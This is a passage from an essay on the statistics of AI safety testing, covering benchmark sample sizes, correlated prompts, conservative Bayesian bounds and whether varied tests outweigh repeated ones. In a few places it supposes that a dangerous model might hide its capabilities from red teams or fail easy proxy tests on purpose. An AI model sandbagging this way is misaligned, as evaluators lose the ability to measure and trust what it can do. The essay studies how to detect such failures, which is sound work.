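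The next table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean prompts needed, with the acceptable rate always half the unsafe one.

| Unsafe harm rate | To halve the odds on it | For an unsafe model to pass less than 5% of the time | To cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

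M's 520 prompts meet all three standards in the top row and none in the others. The right standard depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. At that limit, a clean benchmark can't even halve the odds on harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Cheaper automatic scoring could raise the limit, but ten times as many prompts would only extend the test to harms ten times rarer, so a harm that occurs once in a billion answers would still be too rare to test this way.

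Kaur also compares eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts that the middle standard requires at a harm rate of 1 percent. None has the 2,995 required at 0.1 percent, since the largest has 2,100. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent would get through AdvBench without a harmful answer 59 percent of the time.

Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Suppose a developer wants to show that M has halved its predecessor's harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A test with 520 prompts per model would detect the improvement only 23 percent of the time, and one with 2,100 per model would detect it 59 percent of the time. The developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

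These figures come from the sizes of the suites and from harm rates that Kaur assumed, so they don't show how good the prompts are. One of the eight suites, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too readily, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would put no limit on how often M gives harmful answers, however many questions the suite had. Even for the other suites, the limit holds only for prompts like those in the test, and Kaur found that those prompts are unlike the ones ordinary users write.

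### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Suppose M had given one harmful answer in the 520. That answer is twice as likely at a rate of 0.1 percent as at 0.05 percent, so it gives one bit of evidence for the higher rate. The other 519 answers were clean and give about 0.375 bits for the lower rate. Together, the results give about 0.625 bits against M, which is stronger evidence than the 0.375 bits a clean run would have given in its favour.

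As harm becomes more common, the clean answers provide more evidence, while the failure still provides one bit. A clean run and a run with one failure carry equal weight when the clean run provides half a bit, because the failure then leaves a net 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits in the opposite direction. For 520 prompts, this happens at an unsafe rate of 0.133 percent, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

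| Unsafe rate (acceptable rate is half) | Clean result | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the acceptable rate | 2.77 bits for the acceptable rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 for the acceptable rate | 0.88 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.1% | 0.375 for the acceptable rate | 0.625 for the unsafe rate |
| 0.01% | 0.038 for the acceptable rate | 0.963 for the unsafe rate |
| 0.001% | 0.004 for the acceptable rate | 0.996 for the unsafe rate |

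In the top two rows, even the run with a harmful answer supports the acceptable rate. At a harm rate of 1 percent, for example, one would expect about five harmful answers rather than one. One of Kaur's main findings is that at this rate a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm. The figure is correct but somewhat less impressive because both results favour M. With 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against M only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

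All of this concerns rates, but one reproducible example counts for far more against the claim that M *cannot* produce a certain output. If the testers' method raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the example favours "M can" over "M cannot" by 20 to 1. Kaur warns against comparing that 20 with the 0.77 for a clean run, because the two numbers concern different questions.

### The rule of three

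A developer can also report a clean result without naming a rival harm rate, by giving a 95 percent upper bound. This is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" known to doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

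For M's prompts, the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58 percent, while the exact figure is 0.57 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications so far. They restrict it to samples of more than 30 because it is less accurate for small ones. For M's five red-team campaigns, it would put the upper limit on the success rate at 60 percent, when the exact limit is 45 percent.

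The bound is attractive because it needs no prior. The method behind it gives a limit below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time, which doesn't mean that M's harm rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.57 percent. That probability statement does happen to follow from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, but the informative prior in the earlier table gave a limit of 0.20 percent.

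People often use the upper bound as a cautious estimate in further calculations, which can go badly wrong. *The First Positive* discusses a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000, where none of 13,000 unaffected people had tested positive. If the false-positive rate is really zero, the first person to test positive certainly has the condition. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, the probability is 4.9 percent. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 lowers it to 1.7 percent, so a cautious estimate of the test's error rate could lead a doctor to send a patient home. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means carrying the whole range of plausible rates through the calculation. A developer who uses an automatic detector to search M's logs for rare break-ins could make the same mistake.

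### Prompts that come in families

Every figure so far is based on treating M's 520 prompts as independent. Benchmark writers usually write a smaller number of templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Suppose M's 520 prompts are ten versions each of 52 requests. If all ten versions always came out the same way, the developer would have only 52 independent trials, and a model with a harm rate of 1 percent would have a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful responses, compared with 0.5 percent if all 520 prompts were independent.

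Real families fall somewhere in between. Statisticians measure how similar the results within a family are with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for identical ones. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of the family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts count for about 274 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, it is 3.4, and they count for about 153.

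Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial probability model, in which the harm rate varies from one family to the next. Under that model, with families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, an AI model with a 1 percent harm rate has a 2.6 percent chance of a clean run. The clean result then provides about 2.6 bits of evidence instead of 3.78. Mild clustering therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it, though a reader needs to know the correlation to judge whether the clustering is mild or severe.

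Developers seldom publish it. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's published description of an earlier AI model. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which matters because users receive individual responses. For one of the four prompts, only about half of the responses were harmful. Readers can use the published figures to estimate the share of prompts that draw a harmful response, at between 0.33 and 3.09 percent, but not the share of responses that are harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from large developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, and none with enough information to correct for clustering.

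### What a failed attack is worth

The same formula works for expert campaigns if we replace p_u with the probability that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and p_s with the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. With Kaur's illustrative figures of 90 and 10 percent, one failed campaign gives 3.17 bits in favour of safety. With the rare harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, matching that would take about 4,400 clean prompts.

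Five campaigns against M failed. If those figures hold for all five and the campaigns are independent, the failures give 15.85 bits of evidence that M is acceptable, and the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of 59,000. If the teams also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, the total is 2.92 bits and the factor is less than 8. If they succeed equally often against dangerous and acceptable models, the failures are no evidence either way. The published success rate against dangerous models would be 90 percent in all three cases, so Kaur thinks it should not be reported on its own.

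An attack can succeed against an acceptable model when the bar for success is low. A team that counts any answer about toxic chemicals as a success, even information found in a school textbook, will succeed against almost any model.

The factor of 59,000 is also too high. It holds only if the five teams would fail against a dangerous model for unrelated reasons. If there is a 1 percent chance that the danger lies somewhere none of them would look, the factor drops to about 59.

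A success rate measured on one dangerous model also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The model that a laboratory builds for measuring this rate may not try to hide what it can do. If M were dangerous and did hide what it could do, the same team might succeed 30 percent of the time instead of 90. Five failed campaigns would then provide 1.8 bits of evidence, even with the low 10 percent success rate against acceptable models.

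Even a rough upper limit on the success rate against acceptable models is useful. If the developer can show that a team succeeds against acceptable models at most half the time, and against dangerous ones 90 percent of the time, then a failed campaign provides at least 2.32 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

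## Can a conclusion be reached without agreeing on a prior?

A rough upper limit on how often a red team succeeds against acceptable models was enough to guarantee a minimum amount of evidence, even without the exact rate. Engineers who assess safety-critical software treat priors in a similar way, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and others have since applied it to reactor protection systems and self-driving cars.

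The assessor states only the part of her prior that she can defend. She considers every complete prior consistent with that part, updates each one by Bayes' theorem, and reports the lowest resulting probability of the safety claim. If that probability is high enough, the developer and the sceptic don't need to agree on the rest of the prior.

### The least favourable prior

Suppose M's developer wants to show that M's harm rate on prompts is at most b = 0.1 percent. The developer can defend one statement about the prior, that it puts θ = 90 percent confidence on a harm rate of at most ε = 0.01 percent. (In this literature, "confidence" means the probability that the assessor gives to a claim.) The developer has no view on how the 90 percent is spread over rates up to 0.01 percent, or how the other 10 percent is spread over higher rates.

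Now imagine a sceptic who accepts that statement and fills in the rest so that a clean run helps the developer as little as possible. She starts with the 90 percent. The higher the harm rate, the less probable a clean run is, so among rates up to 0.01 percent it is least probable at 0.01 percent itself, and she puts the whole 90 percent there. She could put some of the other 10 percent between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, but the developer's claim is true at those rates. So she puts it above 0.1 percent, and only just above, because a clean run would soon count heavily against a much higher rate. (At exactly 0.1 percent the claim would still hold, so strictly speaking she can get as close as she likes to the worst prior but never reach it.)

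Only two harm rates are left. Each clean answer has a probability of 0.9999 at the lower rate and 0.999 at the higher one, so 520 clean independent answers favour the lower rate by (0.9999/0.999)⁵²⁰, or 1.6 to 1. The odds rise from 9:1 to 14.4:1, and confidence in the bound rises from 90 to 93.5 percent. After 5,000 clean answers the ratio is 90 to 1 and the confidence is 99.9 percent. In general, after n clean answers,

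lowest confidence in the bound = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) restates the theorem that no prior consistent with the assessor's statement gives a lower figure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, provided the monitor has not yet failed.

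When "not safe" covers a range of unsafe rates, calculating a likelihood ratio requires a prior over those rates. A conservative assessor instead uses the unsafe rate that gives the least support to the claim that the model is safe.

### After one harmful answer

The same method is very severe when the model gives even one harmful answer. Suppose one of M's 520 answers had been harmful. The sceptic would then lower confidence most by assuming that if M is good, it is perfect. A perfect model never gives a harmful answer, so under that assumption the one harmful answer proves that M is not good, and confidence in the bound falls from 90 percent to zero.

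To prevent this, the developer also has to argue that M's harm rate is at least some floor. That is an odd claim for a developer to defend, but it is easy to believe about a large AI model. With a floor of one in a million, the sceptic puts her 90 percent at the floor and her 10 percent at 0.19 percent, the rate at which one harmful answer in 520 is most probable. Confidence then falls to 1.3 percent. To reach 95 percent, M would need about 7,700 prompts with no further harm. Without the harmful answer, 830 would have been enough.

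The sceptic moved her 10 percent from 0.1 to 0.19 percent after seeing the result, which looks like cheating. Salako and Muhammad concede that no assessor could choose such a prior in advance. They argue that an assessor could still have held it, since it agrees with everything she had stated, and that her doubts would then have been justified. I find this acceptable for a safety margin. But the 93.5 percent and the 1.3 percent then come from two different imaginary sceptics, so the fall from one to the other doesn't measure how far any real person should change her mind.

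Recording more detail about the failure can weaken the case for safety further. Suppose the testers sort harmful answers into leaks of private data and dangerous instructions, and the one harmful answer was a leak. The sceptic can suppose that a good M never leaks and that its rare failures are all dangerous instructions. The leak then refutes "M is good" even with the floor of one in a million on the total harm rate, and no number of later clean answers restores confidence. So the developer has to defend a separate floor for each kind of failure. Discarding the record of the failure's kind would raise confidence again without making M any safer. Salako and Muhammad warn that assessments based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the records conservatively.

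### Clean trials that lower confidence

Salako and Zhao drop the assumption, used so far, that M's answers are independent. They use a probability model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability λ that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals the failure rate, the trials are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters and so do successes. At λ = 1 every trial turns out the same way, so a system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 99.9 percent chance of passing every trial, however many there are.

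Suppose M's developer is 99 percent sure that the trials are independent and gives positive correlation a probability of 1 percent. The sceptic assigns that 1 percent to the case that most weakens the safety claim, a harm rate just above 0.1 percent with λ = 1. She keeps a probability of 90 percent on a harm rate of 0.01 percent and puts 9 percent on a rate just above 0.1 percent, both with independent trials.

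| Clean trials | Confidence in the bound, trials certainly independent | With a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 520 | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

With the doubt, confidence peaks at about 4,400 clean trials. After about 23,000 it is lower than before the developer ran any tests.

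The row for 50,000 shows why. If M's harm rate is 0.01 percent and the trials are independent, the expected number of harmful answers is about five, and a clean run has a probability of only 0.67 percent. If the rate is above 0.1 percent and the trials are independent, a clean run is practically impossible. But if the trials are perfectly correlated, it has a probability of 99.9 percent. Multiplying by the priors gives 90 × 0.0067 = 0.6 for the good hypothesis and 1 × 0.999 = 1.0 for the correlated one, so the good hypothesis has a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 38 percent. The correlated hypothesis is now more likely because even a good model would probably have given at least one harmful answer in 50,000 independent trials.

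Salako and Zhao have ordinary mistakes in mind when they discuss perfect correlation. All the tests may have been too easy, or the scorer may be unable to recognise a failure. An automatic judge that passes every harmful answer M gives would produce a clean run, however many tests were used.

A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a piece of software passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, she can be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If she thinks there is a 0.35 percent chance that the tests are positively correlated, the best bound she can support with 99 percent confidence is 1 in 10.

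A few failures can raise confidence. If one answer in the middle of a long run is harmful and the rest are clean, the trials can't all be bound to give the same result, and the sceptic has to assign her 1 percent to a possibility that lowers confidence less. For M, with the floor of one in a million, confidence is 99.6 percent after 50,000 trials with one such failure, compared with 38 percent after 50,000 clean trials.

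The fall also depends on assuming that a good M still has a harm rate of 0.01 percent. If the developer could defend 90 percent confidence that M's harm rate is exactly zero, a clean run of any length would be unsurprising, and confidence would level off at 98.9 percent. Salako and Zhao think such a belief can be reasonable for a reactor protection system simple enough to contain no faults, but not for self-driving car software, which is much more like M.

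The sceptic whose confidence in the bound has dropped to 0.4 percent is nearly certain that the *next* answer in the same series will be clean. Under perfect correlation, the harm rate of 0.1 percent is the chance that the whole series goes wrong from the start, so a clean first answer guarantees that every later answer in that series will be clean too. She doubts whether the series is evidence about M's answers elsewhere. A developer who only cares about more prompts of the same sort, scored in the same way, could fairly ignore the drop in her confidence.

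In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) argue that an assessor needn't decide whether tests are independent, because she can build her doubt about it into the prior. They don't claim that independence makes no difference. Their assessor has a complete prior for the failure rate, and only the correlation between test results is left open. They try three priors for the failure rate, each with an average of 1 in 10,000, and give a 5 percent probability to positive correlation and another 5 percent to negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate.

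As a test without failures gets longer, the conservative confidence at first stays close to the confidence under independence, then rises more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero. This provably happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability at all. Negative correlation has no visible effect, since a long run without failures is poor evidence that successes and failures alternate. Assuming independence therefore does little harm when such a test is short, but more as it gets longer.

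### A different claim has a different worst case

The sceptic's prior also depends on what the developer wants to claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. They solve the problem for predictions, such as the claim that the next 10,000 trials will all be clean.

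With independent trials and the original 90 percent statement, the lowest probability that M's next 10,000 answers are all clean, after 520 clean prompts, is 34 percent. The sceptic gets this figure by putting her 10 percent at a harm rate of about 0.04 percent. At that rate, M would answer all 520 prompts cleanly 81 percent of the time, so the test is only weak evidence against that rate. But M would give at least one harmful answer in the next 10,000 about 98 percent of the time. This prior would have been a poor choice for attacking the earlier claim, because a rate of 0.04 percent is within the bound of 0.1 percent. The 34 percent is well above the 5 percent that c* gives for the same prediction, because c* leaves out the developer's belief that M is very probably good.

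Salako and Muhammad also calculate how many more trials an assessor needs if she leaves most of her prior unstated. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 clean trials to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will be clean. If she holds the same prior but states only how much of it lies below one in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, she needs 46,861. She runs about 42,000 more trials but doesn't have to defend the details of her prior. As she divides the range more finely, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

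### Intervals instead of a worst case

A conservative assessor reports only the lowest probability. Others also report the highest, and use the gap between the two to measure how much the conclusion depends on the prior. Theories that use a range of probabilities in this way are called theories of imprecise probability, and the statistician Peter Walley did much to develop them.

In 1996 Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which is close to Carnap's λ formula. Where Carnap spreads λ imaginary trials evenly over the kinds of result, Walley adds s imaginary trials and allows every way of spreading them. If n_i of n trials had a result of kind i, the lowest probability that the next trial has that result comes from giving it none of the imaginary trials, and the highest from giving it all of them:

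from n_i/(n + s) to (n_i + s)/(n + s)

With s = 2, after 520 clean prompts, the probability that M's next answer is harmful is between 0 and 2/522, or 0 to 0.38 percent. After one breach in 20 agent tasks, the probability that the next task ends in a breach is between 1/22 and 3/22, or 4.5 to 13.6 percent. Before any tests, both intervals run from 0 to 100 percent, which represents ignorance more accurately than a single probability of 50 percent.

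This also settles the earlier disagreement over headings. Walley's interval contains both the developer's 0.10 percent and the critic's 0.29 percent, and it stays the same however anyone subdivides the answers.

When the board asks about more than one answer, the interval can become too wide to support a decision. Under the same model, the probability that the next 10,000 prompts are all clean lies between 0.24 and 100 percent. That width seems justified to me, because 520 prompts provide little evidence about the next 10,000, and a single figure such as 5 percent would hide this.

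The interval for a single answer is narrow only because Walley fixed s. At s = 200 it would run from 0 to 28 percent, and if s could be any size it would stay at 0 to 100 percent however much evidence came in. The general problem, according to Martin and colleagues, is that complete ignorance is too "sticky". If the set includes every possible prior, it includes one that gives probability 1 to M's harm rate being 1 percent, and no clean run will change that. Under the usual way of updating, any claim whose lowest probability was zero before the evidence still has a lowest probability of zero afterwards. So the developer and the critic can leave the headings open, but they have to agree on s, which controls how fast they learn, as Carnap's λ did.

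### Where does the 90 percent come from?

Conservative inference has the same weak point. The developer's statement does a great deal of the work, and someone has to justify it.

| Prior confidence that the harm rate is at most 0.01% | Confidence that it is at most 0.1%, after 520 clean prompts | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 91% |
| 50% | 61% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

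After 520 prompts, the answer is still close to the prior confidence. After 5,000, the tests matter much more, although someone who started at 10 percent reaches only 91 percent. The method does narrow the disagreement, because two people only have to agree that some number in the left-hand column is not too high, rather than agree on a whole curve of probabilities.

The statement must also be stronger than the claim it supports. If the developer could defend 90 percent confidence only in the bound itself, with ε equal to b, the sceptic would put a good M at 0.1 percent and a bad M slightly above it. No test could distinguish the two, so confidence would stay at 90 percent after any number of clean prompts. For testing to raise confidence, the developer must already believe that M is probably much safer than the claim requires.

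Salako and Muhammad list evidence that an assessor might base such a belief on, including earlier test results, the rigour of the development process and experience with comparable systems. They accept that this evidence needn't single out one correct value, and advise trying several. Salako and Zhao say that how to turn such evidence into a prior is an open problem. For M, deciding which systems are comparable raises the reference class problem again. The developer also can't use the 520 prompts both as grounds for the 90 percent and as the test.

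The stricter the requirement, the more the conclusion depends on the prior. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic case for this in a 1993 paper on "ultra-high" dependability in software. Their standard example was the requirement that a critical system on a civil aircraft fail less than once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, too long for anyone to test.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether Bayesian reasoning could make up for the limits of testing. For someone who starts with no strong opinion, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has roughly an even chance of running for another thousand, much as c* implies for M's prompts. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after such a test must have expected nearly that many before it.

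The formula for M behaves the same way. Suppose the bound is one harmful answer in a billion, and the developer starts out 90 percent confident that the rate is ten times lower than the bound. After 100,000 clean prompts, which Kaur takes as the most anyone could feasibly run, that confidence rises to 90.0008 percent. The developer could then announce 90 percent confidence in a one-in-a-billion harm rate after a very large test, even though the developer had almost all of that confidence before testing began.

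Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody can know in advance, from tests of feasible length, that software is this reliable, though they did not rule out that it could be. They also examined the other sources of confidence available at the time and found none strong enough to make up for the limits of testing. A good development process is only loosely related to the product's failure rate. Versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. M's developer can't offer even that kind of proof, because M has no specification of harmless behaviour precise enough for anyone to prove that M meets it.

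## Do varied tests support the claim more than repeated ones?

No feasible number of prompts can show that M does harm less than once in a billion answers. But M's developer also has agent tasks, red-team campaigns and proxy tests. It seems obvious that clean results from several kinds of test support a safety claim more than the same number of clean results from one kind. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence, other things being equal.

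Suppose the developer thinks M is 70 percent likely to be safe and gives 10 percent to each of three dangers: that M often gives harmful answers, that it is careless in long jobs, and that it has a hidden dangerous capability. A safe M passes every test. A dangerous M has a 90 percent chance of failing any test aimed at its own problem and passes all the others. If M passes one set of prompts, the probability that it is safe rises from 70 to 77 percent, and passing two more separate sets raises it only to 78. If M instead passes one set of prompts, one set of jobs and one search for hidden capabilities, the probability rises to 96 percent. More prompts can't help much because they only rule out the first danger.

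If a safe M is certain to pass, the probability that M is safe after passing is the prior probability that it was safe divided by the probability that it would pass. M had a 90 percent chance of passing the three sets of prompts but only a 73 percent chance of passing the three different tests. Repeated results are easier to predict, so they do less to raise the probability that M is safe.

Bayesian textbooks presented such an argument as a proof of the thesis. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, point out that the argument assumes the results are certain if the hypothesis is true. AI tests rarely meet that condition, because a safe model can make a mistake and a tester can raise a false alarm.

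### When it is better to ask the same source twice

Bovens and Hartmann built a probability model for evidence from sources that may be worthless, and developed it further in a 2003 book. In a version applied to M, outside firms examine it and report either "safe" or "unsafe". Each firm is reliable with probability ρ. A reliable firm's report is always right, while an unreliable firm reports "safe" at random with probability a, whether or not M is safe. The developer can't tell which kind of firm it has hired.

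The developer now has two reports of "safe". They could come from two firms or from one firm that examined M twice.

With two firms, each reports "safe" about a safe M if it is reliable, or if it is unreliable and happens to say so, which has a probability of ρ + a(1 − ρ). If M is unsafe, only an unreliable firm reports "safe", with probability a(1 − ρ). The two firms are independent, so both probabilities are squared. With one firm, reliability is settled once for both reports. A reliable firm reports "safe" twice about a safe M, and an unreliable one reports "safe" twice with probability a², whatever M is like. The likelihood ratios, with "unsafe" on top, are therefore

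two firms: [a(1 − ρ)]² / [ρ + a(1 − ρ)]²

one firm twice: a²(1 − ρ) / [ρ + a²(1 − ρ)]

A lower ratio means stronger support for safety.

| Firm is reliable (ρ) | Unreliable firm reports "safe" (a) | Two firms | One firm twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Two firms give stronger support in the top row, as the thesis says, but one firm asked twice gives much stronger support in the middle row. If M is unsafe, the probability of two "safe" reports is about the same in both cases, at 0.8 percent from two firms and 0.9 percent from one. If M is safe, that probability is 3.6 percent from two firms and 10.9 percent from one. It is higher with one firm because a single firm is reliable 10 percent of the time and then gives the right answer twice, while two firms are both reliable only 1 percent of the time.

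The agreement also raises trust in the firm, because an unreliable firm that seldom reports "safe" is very unlikely to do so twice. If M was initially as likely to be safe as not, the probability that the firm is reliable rises from 10 percent to 36 percent after its first report of "safe" and to 85 percent after its second.

Bovens and Hartmann prove that two sources support a hypothesis more than one source used twice exactly when (1 − a)(1 − ρ) is less than one half. Here ρ is the probability that a source is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable source reports in favor of the hypothesis. So a second source can fail to add more support than a repeated test only if sources are probably unreliable and an unreliable source would usually report against the hypothesis.

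For clean safety tests, the second condition is usually false. A judge that can't recognise harm passes everything, and so does a red team that doesn't know how to attack. The bottom row is therefore closer to the developer's situation, where a report from a second firm adds much more support than a second report from the first. The exception is more relevant to alarms. An incompetent red team seldom claims to have extracted a working cyberattack from M, so if an unknown team reports two separate successes, the second makes it more likely that the team is competent. One success from each of two unknown teams could be less convincing.

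### Random mistakes and fixed ones

In this model, an unreliable firm chooses what to report at random each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argued that an unreliable source is more often biased in a fixed direction. For example, a faulty instrument that reads too high today will probably read too high tomorrow.

If the unreliable firm always says "safe" or always says "unsafe", a second report from it adds nothing. The ratio for one firm asked twice is therefore the same as for a single report, a(1 − ρ)/[ρ + a(1 − ρ)], or 0.47 when ρ and a are both 10 percent. The ratio for two firms is the square of that number, 0.22. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 always makes it smaller, so two firms always do better in this case.

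Both kinds of mistake occur in AI testing. A fixed program will repeat any mistake it makes when it scores the same transcript again. An AI judge that picks its words partly at random may change its verdict on a borderline answer from one run to the next, but if its standard for what counts as harmful is wrong, that probably won't change. Scoring M's answers again with the same judge can therefore catch random slips, but it does little to show whether the judge's standard is right.

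Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, studied a third kind of source. In their model, even reliable sources sometimes err, and biased sources report in favour of the hypothesis more often than reliable ones do, as a sponsored study might, or a firm whose next contract depends on M's developer. Two reports from the same source can again support the hypothesis more than reports from two different sources, so Claveau's defence of the thesis depends on his account of bias.

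Claveau also found that when sources shared only some of their causes of error, making them slightly more independent sometimes reduced their support for the claim. This happened only with sources that were at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. Two completely separate sources still supported the claim more than one did.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced these failures to how Claveau measured independence. Claveau raised certain probabilities to a power that ranged from 1 for a single source to 2 for two independent ones. Landes found two kinds of inconsistency in this measure. The measure can give a negative probability. If sources are 60 percent likely to be reliable, 0.1 percent likely always to report in favour and 39.9 percent likely always to report against, then at a power of 1.1 the probability that one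 source is reliable and the other always reports in favour is −0.2 percent.

With the simpler measure that Landes proposes, the new failures disappear, and the thesis holds at every degree of independence in Claveau's model. The failures that Bovens and Hartmann found with wholly separate sources remain, and Landes doesn't claim to have shown that the thesis holds in general.

### A second test can make the first look suspicious

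So far, "varied" has meant that different sources report on the same thing. It can also mean that the tests check different consequences of the hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the thesis can fail for this second kind of variety, even when the sources are probably reliable and any bias is fixed.

Their example is abstract, but its numbers fit the fourth entry in M's record, the failed proxy tests. Suppose the developer thinks M is equally likely to have or lack the dangerous capability. The proxies are easy, so a model with the capability would fail a given proxy only 1 percent of the time, while a model without it would fail 33 percent of the time. The script that scores the answers has a 75 percent chance of working, a 17 percent chance of marking every answer as passed, and an 8 percent chance of marking every answer as failed, perhaps because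 it can't read M's output format.

When the script reports that M failed one proxy, the probability that M lacks the capability rises from 50 to 79 percent. The table gives the probability after a second report of failure.

| | Same script both times | Two independent scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Same proxy answers scored twice | 79% | 94% |
| Two different proxies | 67% | 93% |

When the same script scores both tests, a second failure on a different proxy lowers the probability of the claim from 79 to 67 percent. Even a model without the capability would fail both proxies only about 11 percent of the time, whereas a script that marks everything as failed would always report two failures. The probability that the script is broken in this way therefore rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after the first reported failure and 67 percent after the second.

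The right-hand column applies Claveau and Grenier's formulas to the same numbers. With a second script, both kinds of evidence become strong, and it hardly matters whether the proxies are the same or different. Checking the scoring would help M's developer far more than adding another proxy. A run of failures on questions that M ought to find easy could also mean that M failed on purpose, which a second script wouldn't detect.

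When the two consequences are wholly separate, this kind of failure can occur only if a safe model gives the reassuring result less often than a dangerous model gives the worrying one. Such tests aren't unusual. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening in which tests with the corresponding property were more common than tests without it. They also vary independence by degrees, using Claveau's measure, and find that slightly more varied consequences don't increase support in about 28 percent of the combinations of numbers they consider. Nobody knows how often each combination occurs, so the share of real cases in which variety fails could be higher or lower. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

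### What M's tests have in common

Tests that look different can still go wrong for the same reason. M's tests could all use the same judge, leave out the same kinds of prompts, or be skewed by the same effect of M's training.

Suppose M's developer uses an automatic judge that is 80 percent likely to work and otherwise passes everything. For simplicity, assume a working judge always tells a safe M from a dangerous one. A clean run is then 0.2 times as likely if M is dangerous as if it is safe, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.2. A clean run from a second judge with entirely separate flaws would lower the ratio to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if both judges are built on the same AI model, there may be a 50 percent chance that they work or fail together. The ratio is then halfway between 0.2 and 0.04, or 0.12. If the developer adds more judges from the same family, with the same 50 percent chance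 that they all work or fail together, the ratio approaches 0.10 but never falls below it.

The five red teams in the earlier example raise a similar problem. Their failed campaigns cut the odds that M is dangerous by a factor of only 59 if there was a 1 percent chance that the danger lay somewhere none of them would look. A sixth team with the same habits would add nothing to that factor, but even a mediocre examination of a different kind could. If it caught a dangerous M 70 percent of the time, wherever the danger lay, and flagged an acceptable M 10 percent of the time, a clean result would triple the factor to 177.

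Prompts are harder to compare. Kaur measured how far AdvBench is in wording and meaning from HarmBench, another public benchmark, which has 400 prompts, and how far both are from 9,089 real user queries. The distance was 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks and 0.014 to 0.020 from the benchmarks to the user queries. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant range of hostile prompts. The distances alone don't show redundancy, because redundant benchmarks should be closer to each other than to ordinary queries. They do show that agreement between the two benchmarks doesn't bring us closer to knowing how a model behaves in ordinary use.

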